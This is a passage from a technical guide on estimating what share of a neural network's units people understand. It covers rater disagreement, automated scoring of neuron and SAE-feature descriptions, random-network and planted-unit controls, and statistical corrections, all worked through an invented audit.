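Researchers can also reduce disagreement by asking simpler questions and combining the answers. Raters agree more easily on whether a photograph contains a lizard than on whether a neuron is understandable. Oikarinen and colleagues did this in the $720 crowdsourced study mentioned earlier. They showed a description of a neuron and 15 images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked which images matched the description.

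The researchers wanted to measure how well these answers correlated with the neuron's activation across all the images in a standard collection. Asking three people about every image would have cost about $600 per description. They had 1,000 descriptions to test, from five methods applied to 100 neurons in each of two image models.

They first reduced the number of images. A random selection is wasteful because most concepts are rare. If lizards appear in one image in 1,000, a random 90 will usually contain none. The researchers instead used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so:

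1. An image-recognition model called SigLIP estimates how likely each image is to contain the concept.
2. The sampler favours images where both this estimate and the neuron's activation are far from average.
3. Each answer is weighted by how much the sampler favoured its image. If an image was 50 times likelier to be picked than under random selection, its answer counts a fiftieth as much.

This reached about the same accuracy with a thirtieth of the labels.

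They then allowed for workers' mistakes. On five neurons with clear concepts, where the right answers were known, workers were wrong about 13% of the time. That is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 1% of images contain a lizard, a worker who says "lizard" is right only 6% of the time, because false alarms on the other 99% far outnumber the real lizards. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the lizard is there after several answers:

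| Workers who all say "lizard" | If 1% of such images contain one | If SigLIP put the chance at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 87% |
| 2 | 31% | 98% |
| 3 | 75% | 99.7% |

A majority vote would count the lizard as present in every row. Using these probabilities instead, starting from SigLIP's estimate, cut the number of ratings needed by about another factor of five. Together, the two methods made the study about 150 times cheaper. The resulting design had two workers rate each of 90 images per description, and in the small trial its estimates were off by about 12% on average.

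The savings depend on SigLIP, so the result partly reflects SigLIP's output. This could favor the winning method, Linear Explanations, which also used SigLIP to write its descriptions. Linear Explanations still came first when the researchers left SigLIP out of the pooling, but its lead over the next-best method on one model roughly halved, and SigLIP had still helped to choose the images. Even the winner's average correlation was only 0.19, which may be partly due to remaining label errors. The researchers measured the 13% error rate on easy concepts, so the rate is probably higher for subtle ones.

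### Settling the disagreements in the invented audit

The auditor counts only a "Yes" as understood. Both raters say "Yes" to 230 neurons, and only one says "Yes" to another 40. A third rater, who doesn't know how the others answered, judges those 40 and says "Yes" to 20. The share of neurons rated as understood is therefore 250 of 400, or 62.5%, as before. These 250 neurons went on to the prediction test.

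The auditor should also publish the share that other rules for combining the raters' answers would have given. Requiring a "Yes" from both raters would lower the share to 57.5%, and requiring one from either would raise it to 67.5%. This ten-point gap is about as wide as the range due to sampling, and rating more neurons wouldn't narrow the gap.

A third rater helps less when raters disagree on principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three experts who evaluated AI for mental health disagreed systematically because they worked from different clinical frameworks. An average of their scores would have represented none of their views. Interpretability researchers may similarly disagree about whether two related idioms are one concept or two. They should agree on a rule before rating or report a separate percentage for each rule.

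### When raters agree and are wrong

Agreement between raters is called reliability, and agreement with the right answer is called validity. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes reliability as a precondition for claiming validity, so a reliable measure may still not be valid. For instance, the two annotators of BERT's neurons usually agreed that there was a pattern, but the patterns changed with the texts.

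Raters who see the same excerpts can easily make the same mistake, such as concluding that a neuron responds to music in general when it responds only to jazz reviews. Adding raters then only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Oikarinen and colleagues' pooling has this limitation too, because it assumes each worker errs at random. If a plastic lizard fools one worker, it will probably fool the next, so their matching answers are weaker evidence than the table above implies.

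Disagreements put a lower limit on the raters' error rate. If every neuron has one right verdict, exactly one rater is wrong in each disagreement. With "Maybe" counted as "yes", the audit's 60 disagreements mean at least 60 mistakes in 800 verdicts, so the raters are wrong at least 7.5% of the time on average. The true rate could be much higher, since any number of the 340 shared verdicts could also be wrong. To estimate how many are wrong, the auditor has to include units whose right verdicts are already known.

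## Scoring explanations by machine

People can judge only a few hundred units in a typical audit, but a program can cover a whole network. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a research lab, wrote and scored descriptions for all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. They spent about $0.046 per neuron. At that price, covering the 320,000 neurons in the invented audit would cost about $15,000.

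Automated scores all work in roughly the same way. A program uses a description to make predictions about a unit and compares them with what the unit does. The program may predict where in an image the unit is active, how active it is on each token, whether a passage activates it, or how it changes the network's output.

### Overlap with labelled images

Network Dissection, a method from 2017, was perhaps the first to describe single neurons in image models automatically, according to Oikarinen and colleagues. It needs no language model:

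1. People label the pixels of many images with the concepts they show, such as "dog".
2. The program runs the network on these images and marks the pixels where a unit's activation is above a cut-off.
3. For each concept, it divides the number of pixels that are both active and labelled by the number that are either active or labelled. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
4. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's description, and the unit counts as a detector for that concept if the IoU is high enough.

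Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 3,000, and 800 are in both groups. The IoU is 800 / 3,200, or 0.25, so the unit is a dog detector if the pass mark is 0.2 but not if it is 0.3. The score is low even though 80% of the active pixels show dogs, because the unit is inactive on most of each dog. It may respond only to dogs' heads, in which case it would score much higher if the collection had a label for those.

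Later methods allow more than one label per unit. Compositional Explanations can describe a unit as "cat OR dog", and Linear Explanations can describe it as a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. Longer formulas fit better almost automatically, so an auditor has to decide beforehand how long a formula can be if the unit is still to count as understood.

### Predicting activations from a description

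In its 2023 study of GPT-2, OpenAI had a language model write the descriptions, which removed the need for a list of labels. Atkinson and Feucht describe the procedure:

1. The researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and, for each neuron, kept the 20 that activated it most.
2. GPT-4, acting as the explainer, read activating texts along with the neuron's activations and wrote a short description.
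3. GPT-4 also acted as the simulator. It saw the description and some text, but not the real activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token from 0 to 10.
4. A program calculated the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is the simulation score.

If a is the real activation on a token, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is

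r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

where Σ means a sum over all tokens. For example, let the real activations on five tokens be 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulated ones 0, 0, 9, 1 and 0. The correlation is 0.95, although the simulator missed the weak activation on the last token and predicted one on the fourth that wasn't there. A simulation score depends mostly on the strong activations.

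The researchers also devised a stricter test, the ablation score, in which they put the simulated activations into the network in place of the real ones:

ablation score = 1 − (output change with simulated activations) / (output change with the neuron's average activation)

A score of 1 means the network's output stays exactly the same, and 0 means the description does no better than a constant. This test takes a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

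The score also depends on which texts are used. Most neurons are hardly ever active on randomly chosen texts, so the researchers also calculated a "top-and-random" score from a mix of top-activating and random texts. The average was still only about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused the data.

Cammarata, who started the project, recalls that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by "our most generous measure". This figure is consistent with the top-and-random score and a pass mark of about 0.7. Atkinson and Feucht report that a score of 0.718 is higher than roughly 98.5% of the neurons' scores, so a slightly lower pass mark would give 1.7%. With the pass mark of 0.8 mentioned earlier, the share is about 0.3%, so lowering the mark by 0.1 multiplies the share by about five. Neither mark is a natural boundary. A correlation of 0.7 means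 that the predictions account for about half of the variation in the neuron's activations, and 0.8 means about 64%.

A description can also look right and still meet neither standard. *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a post that applies OpenAI's method to SAE-like features, gives the example of a feature described as "the dollar sign symbol, which represents amounts in financial data". This description had a top-and-random score of 0.38.

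### Yes-or-no questions

Predicting an activation for every token takes a lot of computing, and SAEs have many features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out that one public collection of SAEs, for two fairly small models, would need tens of millions of explanations. The largest open models could need hundreds of millions. The paper uses tests that need less computing, in which a judge, also a language model, only answers yes or no.

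In detection, the judge reads the description and a set of passages, and decides for each passage whether it activates the feature. The usual score is the judge's accuracy:

detection score = (active passages accepted + inactive passages rejected) / all passages

Guessing scores 0.5 if half the passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens should activate the feature. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of features, takes the activating passages from different parts of the activation range. In the other passages, it highlights the same proportion of tokens at random. Fuzzing can catch descriptions that identify the right passages but the wrong tokens. If a feature responds to the word "stop" in articles about driving, the description "text about driving" could do well in detection but would probably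 do worse in fuzzing.

Both tests are easier to pass if the inactive passages are random. The description "music" would pass for a feature that responds only to jazz reviews, because random passages are rarely about music and the judge would correctly reject nearly all of them. EleutherAI, the research group that developed these tests, acknowledges that random inactive passages are a weak check on precision, the share of the judge's "yes" answers that are right. The tests are better at measuring recall, the share of activating passages that the judge finds. One remedy is to take the inactive passages from texts that activate similar features, so that the judge has to distinguish jazz reviews from other writing about music.

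Another way to score a description is to have a language model write new texts that fit it, and then check whether they activate the feature. If the description is too broad, many of the texts won't activate it. But the model may write too narrow a range of texts. EleutherAI's example is a feature involving the word "stop", for which the model might write many sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop".

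### Why 95% accuracy can mean mostly false alarms

The false alarms that made crowdworkers unreliable on rare concepts are also a problem for judges of rarely active neurons. Suppose that a neuron is active on 1% of passages, and that a judge using its description is right on 95% of active passages and 95% of inactive ones. In 10,000 ordinary passages, the results would be:

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
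|---|---|---|
| Judge says "active" | 95 | 495 |
| Judge says "inactive" | 5 | 9,405 |

The judge says "active" 590 times and is right 95 times, or 16%. In general,

precision = s × b / (s × b + (1 − t) × (1 − b))

where b is the share of passages on which the neuron is active, and s and t are the judge's accuracy on active and inactive passages. If s and t stay at 95%, precision is 95% when half of the passages are active, 68% when one in ten is, 16% when one in 100 is, and 2% when one in 1,000 is. For the neuron in the table to reach a precision of 90%, the judge could give false alarms on only about 0.1% of inactive passages.

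The correlation between the judge's answers and the neuron's activity also falls, from 0.90 on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages to 0.38 on the 10,000 ordinary ones. This is one reason the same description can score well on a set with many activating passages and badly on random text.

A detection score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the unit is active. This applies to the 95% accuracy against random text that Tigges and colleagues report for descriptions written by AI agents. The 495 false alarms could come from a description that is too broad or from a judge that misapplies a good one, so low precision doesn't always mean that the description is bad.

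### High scores that failed stricter tests

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations more strictly. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all text that refers to a certain concept, and on no other text. On average, precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50, and the F1 score, which combines the two and is 1 for a perfect explanation, was 0.56. Many activations fell outside the described concept, and many mentions of the concept did not activate the neuron.

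They also tested whether the network uses the neuron to represent the concept in its computation. If it does, changing the neuron's activation should change what the network does with the concept. They found little or no such effect.

This is strong evidence against treating a high simulation score as proof that people understand a neuron. The causal result is less surprising than it sounds, because a network may spread a concept over many neurons, and changing one would then do little even if its description were accurate. Within the group, F1 was almost unrelated to the original score (correlation −0.1), but all of these explanations had high scores, and a correlation over such a narrow range tends to be low. The low F1 is stronger evidence, since OpenAI's method had rated these explanations best.

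The wording of the explanations may be part of the problem. Atkinson and Feucht, summarising the same paper, note that many of the best-scoring explanations are extremely vague, so a judge has to decide what they cover. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language. A program would leave less room for interpretation, though it might be harder for people to read.

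### Agents that test their own explanations

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used AI agents that revise their descriptions after running experiments. An earlier system for image models, MAIA, could edit an image and check whether a neuron's activation changed. *From Input to Output* describes a 2026 agent called DAFI, which writes three descriptions of each SAE feature: what activates it, what it promotes in the output, and how the two are related.

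To score the first description, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that should not. If A is the share of the first group that activates it and B is the share of the second group that doesn't, then

input score = 2AB / (A + B)

This formula gives a score below the plain average when A and B differ. For example, a description with A = 0.95 and B = 0.60 scores 0.74, while the plain average is 0.775. To pass, a description needs at least 0.8 on both A and B.

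For the second description, the agent increases the feature's activation and records which tokens become more likely and which become less likely. A judge then picks out the tokens that fit the description:

output score = (increases that the description covers − decreases that it wrongly covers) / total increases

For example, a feature that responds to cats might promote "cute" and "lovely" and suppress "fierce". Suppose the increases add up to 10, with 7 coming from affectionate words, and "fierce" falls by 2. The description "affectionate words" scores 0.7. "Words describing animals" might cover the same 7 but also "fierce", which would lower the score to 0.5, just enough to pass. A language model rates the description of how the two sides are related on a scale from 1 to 5.

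DAFI revises the descriptions for up to ten rounds, using the scores to decide what to test next. On 100 features, its input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, another agent. Its output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for Token Change, a method without this kind of revision.

DAFI's input and output descriptions both passed for 215 of 250 features, or 86%. But the two descriptions had the same meaning for only 29.3% of these. Someone who knows what activates a feature therefore often doesn't know what the feature does, even if the input score is excellent.

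These scores may be somewhat too high, because the agent keeps the version that does best on the same tests the researchers report. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also both wrote and judged the descriptions. To check for bias, the researchers had GPT-5.6-Sol judge the output descriptions again, and it made the same pass-or-fail decision 87.1% of the time. This agreement is reassuring about the judge, but the prompts could still be too easy.

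### Why a unit gets a low score

A low score can mean that the unit responds to several unrelated things, that the explainer is weak, or that the judge is weak. An auditor can find out which by changing the unit, the explainer, or the judge while keeping the other two the same.

OpenAI's researchers also tested directions in one layer of GPT-2 instead of individual neurons. They started with random directions and had GPT-4 explain each one and simulate its activations. They then adjusted the direction to match the simulation more closely, and repeated the process. The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. GPT-4 could evidently explain and simulate some units well, so the neurons themselves were probably part of the reason for their low scores. The comparison exaggerates the neurons' role, though, because the researchers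 had adjusted the directions to suit GPT-4's explanations.

A unit that mixes several meanings may also be understandable one meaning at a time. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to group the inputs that activate a neuron and describe each group separately. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it found about five groups per neuron before refining its descriptions. Five descriptions will usually fit better than one even if the extra ones don't match distinct meanings, so a higher score from splitting is only weak evidence that the neuron has five meanings.

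Choi and colleagues show how much depends on the explainer. For one neuron, they had GPT-4o-mini write several descriptions, including these:

| Description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
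| Terms related to technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

The neuron, explainer and judge were the same each time. A study that used only one description per neuron would most likely have counted this neuron as not understood. Choi and colleagues therefore generated 25 descriptions for each pole and kept the highest-scoring one. This selects partly for luck, but when they tested the chosen descriptions for 100 neurons on new texts, the scores fell by only 0.04 on average.

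*From Input to Output* provides even clearer evidence that the explainer affects the percentage. The researchers let DAFI keep notes on what had worked for other features, then tested it on a fixed set of features it had not seen. The share for which all three descriptions passed rose from 58% to 92%, although the features themselves had not changed.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model trained to explain its own features generally does so better than a different model given the same training, even if the other model is much more capable. The paper attributes this partly to the model's privileged access to its own internals.

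Choi and colleagues also tested how changing the simulator affects scores. They used two simulators to score the same descriptions of 100 random neurons. One was a small model they had trained for the task, and the other was the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which they prompted as OpenAI had prompted GPT-4.

| | Trained simulator | Prompted simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written descriptions | 0.61 | 0.38 |
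| Descriptions by a human expert | 0.55 | 0.34 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, the average description would pass with one judge and fail with the other. The trained simulator predicts more accurately, but that doesn't make it a better measure of human understanding. Choi and colleagues warn that training could teach a simulator links between certain wordings and activations that no human reader would notice. A description could then score well without helping anyone understand the neuron. OpenAI's researchers had a similar worry about their own scores, but found that people tended to prefer the higher-scoring explanations.

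### What better models have changed

In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. By October 2024, machine-written descriptions from Choi and colleagues scored higher than an expert's for 75 of 100 neurons with the trained simulator, and for 65 with the prompted one. The expert, who co-wrote the study, could see the simulator's scores while revising but wrote about three descriptions per neuron, whereas the machine produced 25. The comparison therefore shows that machines can write good descriptions with little human effort, but it is weaker evidence that they understand neurons better than an expert given the same number of attempts.

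Average scores have also risen, from about 0.15 in OpenAI's study to 0.38 in Choi and colleagues' with a similarly prompted judge. The two studies looked at different networks and used different texts, so better explainers may account for only part of the increase. One of the more worrying results from 2023 was that scores fell steeply as the network under study got larger. Llama-3.1-8B, which Choi and colleagues studied, has about five times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, yet its neurons scored higher, so size alone does not seem to make neurons impossible to explain.

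More capable explainers have not solved the problem of narrow evidence. In the crowdsourced study of image models described earlier, MAIA and another method based on language models did no better than simpler methods. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to the two methods' focus on the images that activate a neuron most, which makes their descriptions too specific.

### Machine scores in the invented audit

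People have so far found 210 of the 400 sampled neurons (52.5%) understandable. The auditor now has a language model describe all 400 and a second model score the descriptions by detection. In each test, half of the passages activate the neuron, and the rest are on similar topics.

| Pass mark | Neurons that pass | Share of the sample | Also passed the test with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 300 | 75% | 204 |
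| 0.8 | 228 | 57% | 190 |
| 0.9 | 120 | 30% | 114 |

An auditor without human results could have reported anything from 30% to 75%, depending on the cutoff. This auditor had chosen a cutoff of 0.8 beforehand, which gave 57%. That is close to the human figure, in part because some of the machine's errors offset each other. It passed 38 neurons that had failed with people and failed 20 that had passed.

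The machine is more useful for extending the human results to neurons that no person has seen. The auditor runs it on the whole network, and 180,000 neurons pass while 140,000 fail. In the sample, people understood 190 of the 228 neurons that the machine passed (83%) and 20 of the 172 that it failed (12%). Applying these rates to the whole network gives

180,000 × 190/228 + 140,000 × 20/172 ≈ 166,000

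or 52.0% of the 320,000 neurons. This is only half a point below the previous estimate, but the margin of error shrinks from 4.9 points to about 3.4, because the auditor now knows how many neurons of each kind the network contains. A different pass mark would change the machine's own percentage a great deal and the corrected one very little.

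## Testing the method on units with nothing to find

The raters in the invented audit accepted most of the neurons they saw, but the auditor doesn't yet know how many they would have accepted if there had been nothing to understand. There are two reasons to check. First, people and language models see themes in unrelated texts. The two annotators in the BERT study both did so in 14% of the sets of random sentences. Second, even an untrained network passes on some of the structure in text. A unit that responds to a single word will look clear to any rater, whether or not training produced that response.

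Researchers check for both problems with control units, for which they know the right verdict in advance. (The uninformative examples in the image tasks did a similar job by measuring how often people could guess correctly.)

### Four kinds of control

| Control | How researchers make it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialised network | They replace the trained weights with random numbers and repeat the whole study | If the score stays high, the text and the network's design can produce it without training |
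| Random direction | They take an arbitrary weighted mixture of a trained network's neurons | If it scores as well as the units under study, those units aren't special |
| Shuffled activations | They keep a unit's activation values but assign them to texts at random | If raters accept it, they are seeing patterns in noise |
| Planted unit | They write a rule, such as "active on the names of months", and calculate the activations from it | If raters reject it, they are missing patterns that exist |

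Only the shuffled unit is certain to be empty. A random direction in a trained network still mixes things that the network represents, and a unit in a random network still responds to particular words. Raters who accept such units may be right about them, so an auditor can't simply count every acceptance as a mistake. (Goodfire also used random directions as a baseline, which a later section covers.)

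### The dead salmon

In the most famous control of this sort, neuroscience researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, but it had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% significance level, a researcher who tests 1,000 places where nothing is happening will find about 50 that seem to respond. Raters run a similar risk when they try one theme after another on the same 20 excerpts until something fits.

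Méloux and colleagues took the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* from this study, and use "dead salmon" for cases where a full analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. Correcting for the number of tests removes the easy cases, but it doesn't remove results that are far better than guessing and yet no better than those from the same analysis of a random network.

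Méloux and colleagues give an example using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT were much better than guessing at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. But when the researchers trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the real BERT did significantly better than the copies. For identifying parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better. Much of the grammatical information is already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input, and survives a pass through random layers, so the researchers don't conclude that the other layers lack it. Guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim about what the trained layers have added.

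Their test compares the trained network with a number of random ones:

p = (1 + random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + random networks tested)

If none of 20 random networks scores as high as the trained one, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. Scoring the random networks takes little time when it is automated, but rating all 20 by hand would take one person about 540 hours at the pace of the invented audit.

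### High scores from untrained networks

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues randomised their one-layer language model by shuffling its weights, then trained an SAE on its activations. Many of the features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them. They concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the text alone would have.

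Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a much larger test. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on several layers of five versions:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
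- the model as it was before training started
- a noise control, which is the trained model with a new random embedding every time a token occurs, so that two occurrences of "the" have nothing in common

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 random features from each SAE and then took the fuzzing test from the previous section for each feature. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen passage with correct highlighting above one with incorrect highlighting. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

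In the largest model, the results for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. Detection results were similar. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that automated scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one. A sample of 100 features could hide a moderate difference in any one layer, but the overlap recurred across layers and model sizes, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. On standard measures of how well an SAE reconstructs activations, the random versions were also mostly closer to the trained model than to the noise control.

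One measure did separate them. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i in its top-activating examples. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, so most of their features remained tied to one or a few tokens. The noise control had high entropy throughout, but its features were hard to explain. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched a description.

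In one published example from a model with random weights, a feature's description was about people or entities with authority over something, but its top examples were an orchestra from Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. A better description would have been "the token 'Stark'". In another example, a feature from the model before training was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or Asics shoes.

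Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that the text already has the kind of structure that SAEs look for, and random layers preserve it. Any passage contains only a few of all possible words, so its representation x is a sum of a few vectors from a long list. This can be written as x = Dz, where the columns of D are the vectors in the list and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the vectors but not z, so an SAE can still look for z.

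The other explanation is that random layers amplify this structure or create it. To test this, the researchers passed artificial data through a small random network. Even when the input was Gaussian noise, SAEs could reconstruct the output with fewer or weaker features than they needed for the input. The experiments provide some support for both explanations, but the researchers don't say which matters more in a language model.

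### Real but trivial

These scores can be defended as correct, since the "Stark" feature is active on "Stark" and a judge who is told so can predict when it will be active. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a random network still performs a simple computation, and that an SAE may describe it faithfully. But a high score does not show that someone has understood what the network learned.

This reply is largely convincing, and it limits how much the random-network result can undermine an understood share. Single-token units belong in the share if it counts units whose activity people can predict, but a high score is not enough if it counts units whose part in the learned computation people understand. Méloux and colleagues list this kind of mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed as a type of error separate from statistical noise.

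But the reply doesn't justify using an average score to compare methods or networks. If easy single-token features can raise a random network's average to that of a trained one, they can also hide a real difference between two trained networks. An auditor can reduce this problem by listing single-token units separately, as in the invented audit.

Another way to tell learned features from trivial ones is to look at their effects on the network's output, which the SAE wasn't trained on. For instance, Bricken and colleagues' base64 feature raised the probability of more base64 text, an effect we wouldn't expect from random output weights.

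Heap and colleagues studied one family of models and don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from training. They note that in earlier work on chess, SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, and suggest this is because useful ideas in chess, unlike most words, aren't necessarily rare. Their result concerns SAE features, so an auditor who counts neurons would need a separate random baseline.

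### Random parts inside the SAE

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds. In the first, the feature directions were random and training couldn't change them. In the second, the directions started out random and training could change them only slightly. In the third, random weights determined what each feature responded to, and training could adjust only its threshold and its direction in the reconstruction.

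For each SAE, GPT-4o-mini described 200 random live features and took a detection test with 50 activating and 50 random texts. For one SAE design, the ordinary version averaged 0.90, and a version whose directions could change only slightly averaged 0.88. When random weights determined what the features responded to, about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7, so an auditor with a pass mark of 0.7 would have called them understood.

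The comparison between 0.88 and 0.90 is less damning than it looks, because "slightly" allowed quite a lot of learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction at that limit can have a component of 0.6 at right angles to its starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). That is large in this model's 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. These SAEs could also learn when each feature should be active.

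The stricter baselines fell behind on some tests. In one, the researchers replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for another city, such as Tokyo, to see whether the model would change its answer about the city's country but not, say, its language. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.73 and the slightly flexible baselines did as well or better, but those with fixed random directions scored only about 0.6. Training the directions therefore helped, although the random ones did surprisingly well.

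Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and gave four SAE designs the correct number of features to look for. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right units to count.

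Artificial activations can't test the descriptions, though, so an auditor who wants to test raters has to plant units in real text. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used 16,384 planted features to check several SAE benchmarks, but had to leave out automated explanation scores because the planted features had no text to describe. On a real SAE, the explanation score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of only 0.004, which is evidence that the score is reliable but not that it is valid.

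### Correcting the invented audit

The auditor mixed 200 control units into the sample, 100 empty and 100 planted. To make the empty units, the auditor copied the activation values of real neurons onto randomly chosen excerpts. The planted units follow written rules, from easy ones such as "names of months" to harder ones such as "numbers that count people". At two minutes per pole, the controls added about 13 hours to each rater's work.

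Suppose the raters accept 30 of the empty units and 95 of the planted ones, counting "Maybe" as acceptance. By that standard they accepted 72.5% of the real neurons, so this is the figure to correct. (A 30% error rate isn't as careless as it sounds. A unit passes if either pole seems to make sense, so raters need to be fooled by only about 16% of the empty poles.)

The raters' sensitivity is the share of understandable units that they accept, here 0.95. Their specificity is the share of empty units that they reject, here 0.70. The share they accept overall is

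observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges. In the audit it gives

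(0.725 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.425 / 0.65 ≈ 0.65

or about 209,000 neurons in the whole network. In the sample, that means about 262 understandable neurons and 138 opaque ones. The raters accepted about 248 of the first group and 42 of the second, which adds up to the 290 they passed. The correction can't identify those 42.

With these error rates, raters would accept 30% of the neurons in a network where none was understandable. An observed share below 30% would make the corrected share negative, which is impossible. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that the formula often does this. They also criticise users who treat the test's error rates as exactly known, when those rates are also estimates from a sample.

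The margin of error therefore has to include the controls. Lee and colleagues give a formula that, without its small-sample adjustments, amounts to

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − c)² × t(1 − t)/m₀ + c² × s(1 − s)/m₁) / (s + t − 1)

where p is the observed share, c is the corrected share, s is sensitivity and t is specificity. The numbers of real neurons, empty units and planted units are n, m₀ and m₁. The result is 9.3 percentage points, so the range is roughly 56% to 75%, compared with 68% to 77% before the correction. The earlier range was narrower only because it assumed that the raters made no mistakes.

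Even if the raters judged all 320,000 neurons, the uncertainty from the controls would leave a margin of 6.4 points. Adding another 200 controls would reduce the current margin to about 8.1 points, almost as much as adding 400 neurons would.

The 52.5% from the prediction test needs less correction for false acceptances, because a neuron that nobody understood would pass only about 2% of the time. That test also set a higher standard, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

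### If raters make different mistakes on real neurons

The correction relies on the strong assumption that raters make mistakes on real neurons at the same rates as on the controls. A real opaque neuron may respond to three unrelated topics, and a rater who sees a cluster of excerpts about one of them may be more likely to accept that neuron as understandable than an empty unit. Real understandable neurons may also be subtler than the planted ones, so raters may miss more of them.

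| Opaque neurons accepted | Understandable neurons accepted | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 65% |
| 40% | 95% | 59% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% |
| 30% | 85% | 77% |
| 40% | 85% | 72% |

The 9.3-point margin doesn't include this uncertainty, and some of these values lie outside the range of 56% to 75%. In the last row, the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out, so the raters' original figure is almost right.

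Error rates can differ a lot between sources even when the judge is the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used an AI judge to mark two language models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the denominator of the correction formula, was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. Fiedler shows that when someone measures a judge's error rates on one source and applies them to another, the correction divides any mismatch by this denominator, so a poor judge makes the resulting bias much larger. In one comparison, the correction favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

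The auditor can make the assumption more plausible by using controls that look more like real neurons. To imitate an opaque neuron, the auditor could combine excerpts from three understandable neurons, so that each theme covers about a third of the excerpts and no single description reaches the 80% mark. To imitate a subtle neuron, the auditor could plant a unit that follows its rule only most of the time. If the raters' error rates on these controls are close to 30% and 5%, the 65% figure becomes more credible. If not, the auditor should report the range of shares that the different controls imply.

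## Measuring how much of the computation the understood parts carry

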